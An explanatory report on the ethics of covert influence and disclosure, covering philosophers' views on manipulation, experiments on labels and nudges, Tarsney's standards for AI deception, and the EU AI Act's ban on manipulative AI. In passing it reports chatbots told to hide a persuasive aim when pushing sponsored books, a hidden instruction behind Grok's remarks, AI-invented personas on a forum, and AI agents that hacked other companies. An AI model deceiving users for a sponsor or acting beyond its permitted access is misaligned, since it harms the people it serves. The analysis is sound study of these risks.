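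This combination helps separate consent from benefit. Consent can cancel the presumption against secret influence, as it does for the magician's audience. A good result can only outweigh a wrong, and it can justify secrecy only if the result depends on secrecy. The interrogator may meet that condition, because terrorists seldom reveal information about their bombs when questioned honestly. The supermarket probably doesn't, because it could have told Ruth about the list.

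Shlomo Cohen rejects even the presumption. In his 2025 book, he claims that manipulation is "not even typically bad" and that it seems bad only because the most extreme examples are. The book's first chapter, *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025), describes an ordinary morning. You wake to a clock you have set ten minutes fast. You tell your small daughter that getting dressed quickly will show she is a grown-up, and you send a colleague a slightly dramatised excuse for being late. On the stairs, you give your grouchy landlord a big smile to stay on his good side. Cohen counts all of this as manipulation, and little of it seems sinister.

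Cohen argues in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that manipulation isn't pro tanto wrong, because no feature that might make it wrong is present in every case. Some manipulation involves no deception, some no exploitation, and some no disrespect for autonomy. He doesn't think it's pro tanto bad either, given how much it eases social life.

This is a strong argument against anyone who thinks that all manipulation is wrong for the same reason. It is less useful for judging secret influence. The fast clock deceives only the person who set it, and the landlord can probably guess why a tenant is smiling at him. The dramatised excuse does hide something the colleague might want to know, and the colleague could fairly be annoyed. The fact that most cases are harmless is also no reason to be relaxed about manipulation where it could do serious harm. Cohen accepts that manipulation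 is often morally bad, so he can still condemn the book promotion, though not merely for being manipulation.

### Doing without a definition

In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023), the philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong because it infringes some other right, such as a right against a particular kind of interference. She opposes the common view that its wrongness can be explained without mentioning any other wrong, for example by describing what manipulation does to a person's reasoning. On this view, ethicists don't need a definition of manipulation, because they can ask which rights people have instead.

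*Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer 2024), a reply to Gibert, describes several of Gibert's examples. In one, a saleswoman shows a customer expensive suits first so that he will be willing to pay more for ties. In another, a basketball player taunts an opponent for playing cautiously so that he will take foolish risks. The saleswoman and the player both make someone reason worse, but Gibert thinks neither does anything wrong.

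Anne Barnhill advises starting from the feature that prompted the complaint, which leads to a similar practical conclusion. In the book promotion, that feature is the hidden payment. One can object that it costs readers money or gives them no chance to refuse, without deciding whether it counts as manipulation.

Parmer objects that people disagree about whether tactics like the saleswoman's are innocent. Manipulation may be permissible in basketball, but he thinks the conventions of the game could explain why, so manipulation could still be wrong by default. He also objects that Gibert brings in rights as she needs them. In one of her examples, Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him truthfully that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue doesn't want him. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer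 replies that Gibert has no general theory of such rights, and that people may also have a right not to be manipulated. To find out whether they do, philosophers would have to go back to asking what manipulation is.

This is a reasonable demand to make of a philosophical theory, but most practical decisions don't require one. A company can decide to disclose payments without settling the debate. The soup list and the angry feed are the harder cases for Gibert, because it is difficult to name a right that either infringes. She could reasonably conclude that the supermarket did nothing wrong. The feed is more troubling, since a complaint about power may be serious even if the feed infringes nobody's individual rights.

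### Sunstein's right against manipulation

Cass Sunstein, in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025), says it is time to recognise a moral right not to be manipulated, whereas Gibert does not rely on such a right. Sunstein is more cautious about a legal right, because a law against manipulation could easily be too vague or too broad. He would start by banning the most egregious practices, because he thinks manipulation is sometimes a form of theft. His examples include hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. He thinks an approximate definition of manipulation is enough for this purpose.

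Sunstein (2022), in *Manipulation As Theft*, gives two grounds for a moral right not to be manipulated. The Kantian ground is that manipulation deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The welfare ground is that manipulation replaces the choices of people who are likely to know their own situation best with the choices of outsiders who know less. The moral right therefore rests on autonomy, disrespect and harm. The legal right rests mainly on harm, because Sunstein uses considerations of welfare to decide where to start.

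The argument from welfare gives some reason to object even to the soup list. If a supermarket secretly steers everyone over sixty away from salt, it will also steer a customer whose doctor has told him to eat more of it. Ruth happened to benefit, but leaving the choice to people who know their own circumstances is safer. This reason weakens as companies learn more about their customers. A chatbot may eventually predict better than the reader can which history of Rome she would enjoy. The argument from welfare would then depend on whether the chatbot uses that knowledge for her benefit or the publisher's.

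The comparison with theft works best for cases like a free trial that quietly becomes a paid subscription, which takes money for something the customer never chose. It fits the book promotion less well, because the reader gets a book and may like it. Extending the law to such cases would protect more people, but it would also give officials more power to decide which choices are genuine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses Sarah Skwire's related worry that experts may blame manipulation for choices simply because they find those choices irrational. Talk of protecting autonomy could then become a way to override the choices of people with less influence.

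Sunstein's right hardly applies to the angry feed, because theft requires a thief and a victim who has lost something. Each of the feed's users has lost very little, and nobody set out to take it. A law to address the company's power over what people read would have to limit that power or hold the company accountable for how it uses it, and whoever enforced the law would also gain some power over what people read.

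## Whether disclosure removes the problem

If secrecy is what makes influence wrong, disclosure should fix the problem. The reader in the book promotion didn't know about the payment, so a line reading "the publisher paid for this recommendation" should answer her complaint. Whether it does depends on whether she uses that information and on how the company behaves after disclosing it.

### Influence that someone could defend in public

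The political philosopher John Rawls's publicity condition requires that people could accept principles of justice while knowing that everyone else accepts them too. This rules out principles that work only if people don't know about them. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein adapted the condition into a rule that governments shouldn't adopt any policy they would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to their own citizens. They think officials who break this rule risk embarrassment when the truth comes out and, more importantly, fail to respect the people they govern.

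The rule works well in some cases. The supermarket could announce that it puts low-salt soups first for customers over sixty, and few would object. No company would want to defend recommending whichever book pays it the most while letting readers think it had other reasons. But the rule only requires that influencers be able to defend what they do, so they can satisfy it without disclosing anything. The supermarket would have had a good answer if Ruth had asked about the soup list, but she didn't ask, so she learned nothing about it.

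Thaler and Sunstein also consider a government that announces it will put subliminal messages on television to discourage violent crime, heavy drinking and tax evasion. They tend to think this policy is objectionable even though it is public and its aims are good, because people can't see the messages and so can't monitor them.

Luc Bovens distinguished in 2009 between being transparent about a type of influence and being transparent about its tokens, the individual uses of it. The announcement is transparent only about the type. A viewer who has read about the policy still can't tell whether a particular film contained a message about tax or one about re-electing the minister. Bovens asks that a watchful person be able, in principle, to spot each nudge. He doesn't require a warning with every one, since he thinks many nudges work best when people don't notice them.

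Most online disclosure warns people about a type of influence without identifying each instance. Voters in the eight-week study of stealth persuasion had read in the consent form that they might encounter persuasive material, but they couldn't tell from this which remark about household bills was part of it. A "Sponsored" label works better because it marks a particular reply. A feed could likewise print "shown because you are likely to reply" under each post, though someone scrolling past hundreds of posts would probably soon stop reading the notices.

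### Telling people about a nudge

Experiments on defaults have mostly not confirmed the worry that nudges stop working once people know about them. In 2015 George Loewenstein and three colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document recording what medical treatment someone wants if they become too ill to say. The form's default favoured prolonging life for some participants and comfort for others. The researchers told some participants about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The default still influenced choices in both groups.

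Hendrik Bruns and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in 2018 in which participants could give money towards reducing carbon emissions, with a default amount already filled in. They told some participants that the default might influence them (in effect, the mechanism), others what it was for (the intent), and others both. The default raised contributions, and none of the disclosures significantly weakened it.

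Loewenstein's team took their result as a sign that defaults needn't depend on deceit. These defaults weren't manipulation by Strudler's condition, which is that manipulation works only because its target is unaware of it. The result should reassure anyone who objected only to the secrecy, but worry anyone who feared that defaults push people into treatments they don't want, because the announcement gave people little protection.

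The results may not extend to other kinds of influence. A default can work because people take it as advice or can't be bothered to change it, and both can still happen after disclosure. But the nurse who asks about holidays as the needle goes in relies on the patient not thinking about why. Many participants in Bruns's experiment probably also approved of the default's purpose. People might have reacted differently if they had learned that it was meant to enrich the experimenters.

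### Labelling a message as AI-written

In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested whether people discount an argument when they learn that AI wrote it. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by just under 10 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

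By contrast, disclosing a chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions weakened its effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast makes sense, because a reader who learns that AI wrote an argument still doesn't know what anyone wants from them.

A label can therefore be true but have little to do with the complaint. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and tells them they should be ashamed of ordering a meal. He points out that anyone who defines manipulation as hidden influence must specify what has to be hidden. If the hidden part is how the influence was produced, any AI-written influence that isn't labelled as such counts as manipulation. Adding "written by AI" to the assistant's remark would then stop it from counting as manipulation,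 although the user would feel just as ashamed.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change the adviser's behaviour. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked participants to estimate the value of the coins in several jars. These estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate answers. Other participants, who could examine the jars closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, others when the estimator guessed high. The researchers disclosed this second arrangement to only some of the estimators.

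| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | about $16 | about $14 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

The disclosure did make estimators more sceptical. Their estimates were about $6 below the advice when they knew about the incentive, compared with about $3 when they didn't. But advisers raised their advice by about $4 when the incentive was disclosed, so the estimates were still higher than without disclosure. Cain and his co-authors suggest that advisers exaggerated both because they expected estimators to discount the advice and because they felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

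A warning might make the company that writes a chatbot's instructions feel it has permission to push harder, though presumably it doesn't affect the chatbot this way. Once a reply carries a "Sponsored" label, the company no longer has to make its chatbot hold back to avoid notice. In the book experiment, the labelled chatbot sold more sponsored books than the one instructed to conceal its aim. A company that labels its chatbot's replies therefore still has to limit what the chatbot may do to make a sale.

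### Two readings of a label that changes nothing

When a label has no effect, people may have taken it into account, judged the content on its merits, and reached the same conclusion they would have reached without it. Or they may have seen the label, and even believed it, but not used it in their decision. Disclosure has worked in the first case, but in the second it gives the company an excuse and doesn't protect the reader.

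A plausible explanation of Gallegos and colleagues' result is that people judged the arguments on their merits. The case for paying student athletes doesn't get stronger or weaker when readers learn who wrote it. Still, the fact that people believed the label doesn't show that they judged this way, because someone can know a fact and not think of it when deciding.

This explanation is less plausible for the sponsored books, because sponsorship was assigned at random and the chatbot praised those books beyond anything in the catalogue. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* also reports that when the researchers explained everything afterwards, the share of people keeping their book fell about as much among those who had seen warnings and labels throughout as among those who had seen neither. If the first group had already allowed for the sponsorship, hearing about it again should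 have made less difference. However, the researchers' explanation contained more than the labels had, and some people may have disliked learning that they were being tested.

An experiment could distinguish the two readings by varying how much a recommendation depends on trust. Suppose a chatbot recommends a history of Rome and readers can read a sample chapter. Some readers get good reasons that the sample supports, some get reasons that the sample contradicts, and some get only "trust me, you'll love it". Half of each group also see a label saying that the publisher pays for every sale.

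| Recommendation | If people judge on the merits and use the label | If the label doesn't reach their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons, supported by the sample | Many accept, with or without the label | The label makes no difference |
| Reasons that the sample contradicts | Few accept, with or without the label | The label makes no difference |
| "Trust me, you'll love it" | The label sharply reduces acceptance | The label makes no difference |

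The last row matters most because a recommendation without reasons is only as reliable as the adviser. A reader who learns that the adviser earns money from the sale should therefore trust the recommendation less. The second row provides a check, because if readers accept bad reasons as readily as good ones, they aren't judging the reasons on their merits.

The researchers could then ask some of the readers who see the label, just before they choose, who gains if they buy the book. If this question reduces acceptance where the label alone didn't, those who saw only the label weren't taking it into account when they chose. The experiment would need to be large, because the margin of error in the book study was wide enough that the labels could have had no effect or reduced sponsored choices by about 12 points.

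### Explanations that manipulate

A company could go beyond labels and explain how its system works, but explanations influence people too. *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (Klenk, 2023) examines an argument by Hao Wang about the FICO credit score, which more than 90 per cent of American lenders use. FICO publishes the kinds of data it relies on, so people learn that paying bills on time improves their score. Wang argues that they come to treat the score's standards as natural and objective and stop asking whether the system is fair, which suits the lenders. Wang concludes that transparency can manipulate people by exploiting their vulnerabilities.

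Klenk accepts the conclusion but not the argument. People follow norms all the time, and he doesn't see why doing so should count as a vulnerability. If the credit system is unfair, it was unfair before anyone explained it, and withholding the explanation from borrowers would hardly be better. Someone might reply that the explanation keeps an unfair system in place longer. Klenk answers that nobody has shown this, and that failing to free people from a bad system isn't the same as harming them further.

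His own argument uses the indifference view, on which manipulators choose their methods for some purpose other than revealing reasons. He separates the decision to explain an algorithm from the choice of how to explain it. An organisation might decide to explain its algorithm because it thinks transparency is right, but still manipulate people if it then chooses a video over a written explanation to win favour with users and researchers. Choosing the video because people learn better from videos would not be manipulative.

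This has an awkward consequence, which Klenk accepts. An explanation that informs people by luck counts as manipulative, but a well-meant one that confuses everybody doesn't. Two organisations could publish the same video and only one would have manipulated its viewers. Calling an organisation manipulative describes the organisation, but viewers mainly want to know whether the video is accurate and whether it omits anything important.

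Klenk also says that transparency can be manipulative when the motive is to comply with a regulation. That seems too strong for a dull but accurate notice that a company prints only because the law requires it. The company may not be trying to influence readers at all, in which case the notice wouldn't meet his definition.

The view is more useful for judging how a company designs its disclosures. Klenk suggests looking at which methods an influencer could have used and which it chose. Suppose a platform tests three explanations of its feed and keeps the one after which the fewest people change their settings. Every sentence in the explanation may be true, but the platform chose it to keep people from changing their settings.

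### What people would endorse if they knew more

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, judges influence by its effect on people's beliefs and choices, whether or not anyone hid it. He calls an AI's statement deceptive if it tends to move someone's beliefs away from those they would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it does the same to their choices. A person is in these conditions when they have seen all the publicly available information relevant to a question and have had enough time to think about it.

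Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she would enjoy a book, and would put it at 60 per cent after reading everything available. A chatbot that raises her estimate to 70 per cent has brought her closer to that informed estimate, from 20 points away to 10. A chatbot that raises it to 95 per cent has deceived her, even though it moved her in the right direction, because she is now 35 points away.

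Tarsney wants a stricter standard for AI than for people, and one that doesn't depend on whether AI has intentions. He rejects secrecy as a requirement for manipulation because advertisements and political messages can manipulate people who know what is going on. He also doesn't want developers or regulators to decide what is good for everyone. An AI that exaggerated the short-term benefits of exercise would fail his test if its users wouldn't endorse their choice after learning the facts, even if it made them healthier.

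By this standard, the soup list is probably fine, since Ruth would still choose less salt if she had all the facts. A secretly paid book recommendation is probably fine too, if an honest adviser would have picked the same book. If Ruth or the reader still has a complaint, its basis lies outside Tarsney's definitions.

The definitions also have a stranger consequence, because Tarsney doesn't assume that people in semi-ideal conditions reason well. Suppose someone would still believe that vaccines are dangerous after seeing all the evidence and thinking about it for a month. A truthful statement that persuades her they are safe moves her away from the belief she would endorse, so it counts as deceptive. Tarsney could accept this result to avoid letting anyone else decide what she ought to believe, but it is a serious drawback.

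One of his remedies is a form of disclosure he calls "extreme transparency". AI-written text would carry a code that lets readers look up the exact model that produced it, the prompt, and the full, unedited output. This record would have exposed the instruction behind Grok's remarks about South Africa and the permission to invent personas on r/ChangeMyView. For slants that no prompt would reveal, knowing which model wrote each message would at least help investigators find patterns.

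Few people would read the prompts, but they wouldn't need to if other software read them instead. Tarsney's second remedy is "defensive systems", AI systems that check what other AI systems write and add context. Under a recommendation for a history of Rome, such a system might note that historians dispute a chapter and that two rival books cover the same period. Developers could train it by rewarding notes that bring people's views closer to those they reach after a long inquiry. The law could require the notes, companies could adopt them as an industry standard, or charities could offer them through a browser add-on.

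Tarsney thinks defensive systems would have an advantage even over more capable systems that try to mislead, because it is easier to lead people towards what they would believe on reflection than away from it, and because liars have to keep their lies consistent. He points out that most scams fool only a tiny fraction of their targets. The book experiment is a reason for caution, because the chatbots there rarely contradicted the catalogue and so had few lies to keep consistent. Many of the readers also probably had no settled view for a defensive system to appeal to.

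There are also practical difficulties. Tarsney estimates that testing a single model properly against his standard would take thousands of hours of human work, so he wants to automate it. But when Srivastav and colleagues tested AI judges on detecting hidden agendas, the judges made too many mistakes to be reliable where such agendas are rare. Whoever trains the defensive system also gains influence over what everyone reads, and Tarsney would make the notes compulsory only with very strong assurances that the training was politically neutral. Finally, a note is a kind of label, and people may ignore it. They are more likely to heed a note than the word "Sponsored", since it tells them something about the book, but only testing can show how much more likely.

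### What Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits

European law treats disclosure as helpful but not always sufficient. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act would have banned "subliminal techniques" that could cause harm. The legal scholar Tegan Cohen (2023) argued that this ban was poorly suited to systems that find and exploit weaknesses in how individuals make decisions. The European Parliament pressed for broader wording, and the final text also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

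The prohibition, in Article 5(1)(a), has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets the article. According to its *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the article means. The Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* lists four conditions that must all be met for the prohibition to apply.

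The ban applies only if someone sells an AI system, puts it into service or uses it, so it covers both the developer of a model and a company that builds a chatbot on it.

To be prohibited, a system must use a technique that is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. A subliminal technique works "beyond a person's consciousness", which the European Commission takes to mean that the person remains unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on their decisions. Read literally, this would cover any hidden mechanism, including those in most feeds. But most of the Commission's examples are things like images too brief to notice and sounds too quiet to hear. The Commission also advises reading the prohibitions narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, so a court might well limit "subliminal" to techniques like these.

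EU law doesn't adopt the covertness thesis, even though the Commission describes manipulation as covert in most cases. The law's ban on manipulative techniques can apply when people know about an attempt to influence them but can't resist it. These techniques include messages that a system tailors to someone's personal data or weaknesses.

The European Commission reads "purposefully" as covering manipulation that nobody intended, although the word seems to require intent. A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rewarded them when giving feedback. The Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider took suitable precautions.

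The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. Following consumer law, the European Commission asks whether the technique is likely to do this to an average member of the group it affects. If a system tailors its influence too closely for an average person to be a useful guide, authorities may look at particular individuals instead.

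The distorted decision must cause significant physical, psychological or financial harm, or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, but the effect on individuals must always be significant. This requirement excludes most of the cases that philosophers discuss. For example, a reader who buys a mediocre history of Rome has not lost enough to meet it, and a user whose feed has made them slightly colder towards their neighbours probably hasn't either.

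The soup list is outside the ban for the same reason. The European Commission even gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, which it doesn't consider likely to cause significant harm. Its examples of deception include a chatbot that clones a relative's voice to defraud someone. The Commission places an AI companion that is merely more engaging because it seems human outside the ban, but says one that makes users emotionally dependent may fall within it if serious harm is likely.

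Disclosure isn't a complete defence. The European Commission encourages companies to explain what their systems can do, and says that visible labels on chatbots and deepfakes reduce the risk of deception. But it adds that some of these techniques may distort people's behaviour despite the notices, and that the ban can then apply if the harm is significant. This fits the evidence that people can believe a label without acting on it.

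Consent counts for more than disclosure. The European Commission wouldn't call a language-learning app manipulative for using subliminal techniques if it did so openly and its users had freely chosen it. Like the television viewers in Thaler and Sunstein's example, these users couldn't recognise each message. But each user chose the app and can stop using it, whereas the government decided for all the viewers at once.

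### Enforcement so far

Companies that break the prohibition face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce it, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. In September 2026, Denmark's regulator completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, covering telemarketing and other industries (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). No authority appears to have fined anyone under Article 5(1)(a) yet.

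The Commission's AI Office has separate responsibilities for the most powerful models, and the new rules cover "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk. The office was adding 38 enforcement staff in the summer of 2026 (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). That October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation concerned AI agents that had hacked other companies, not manipulation (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).
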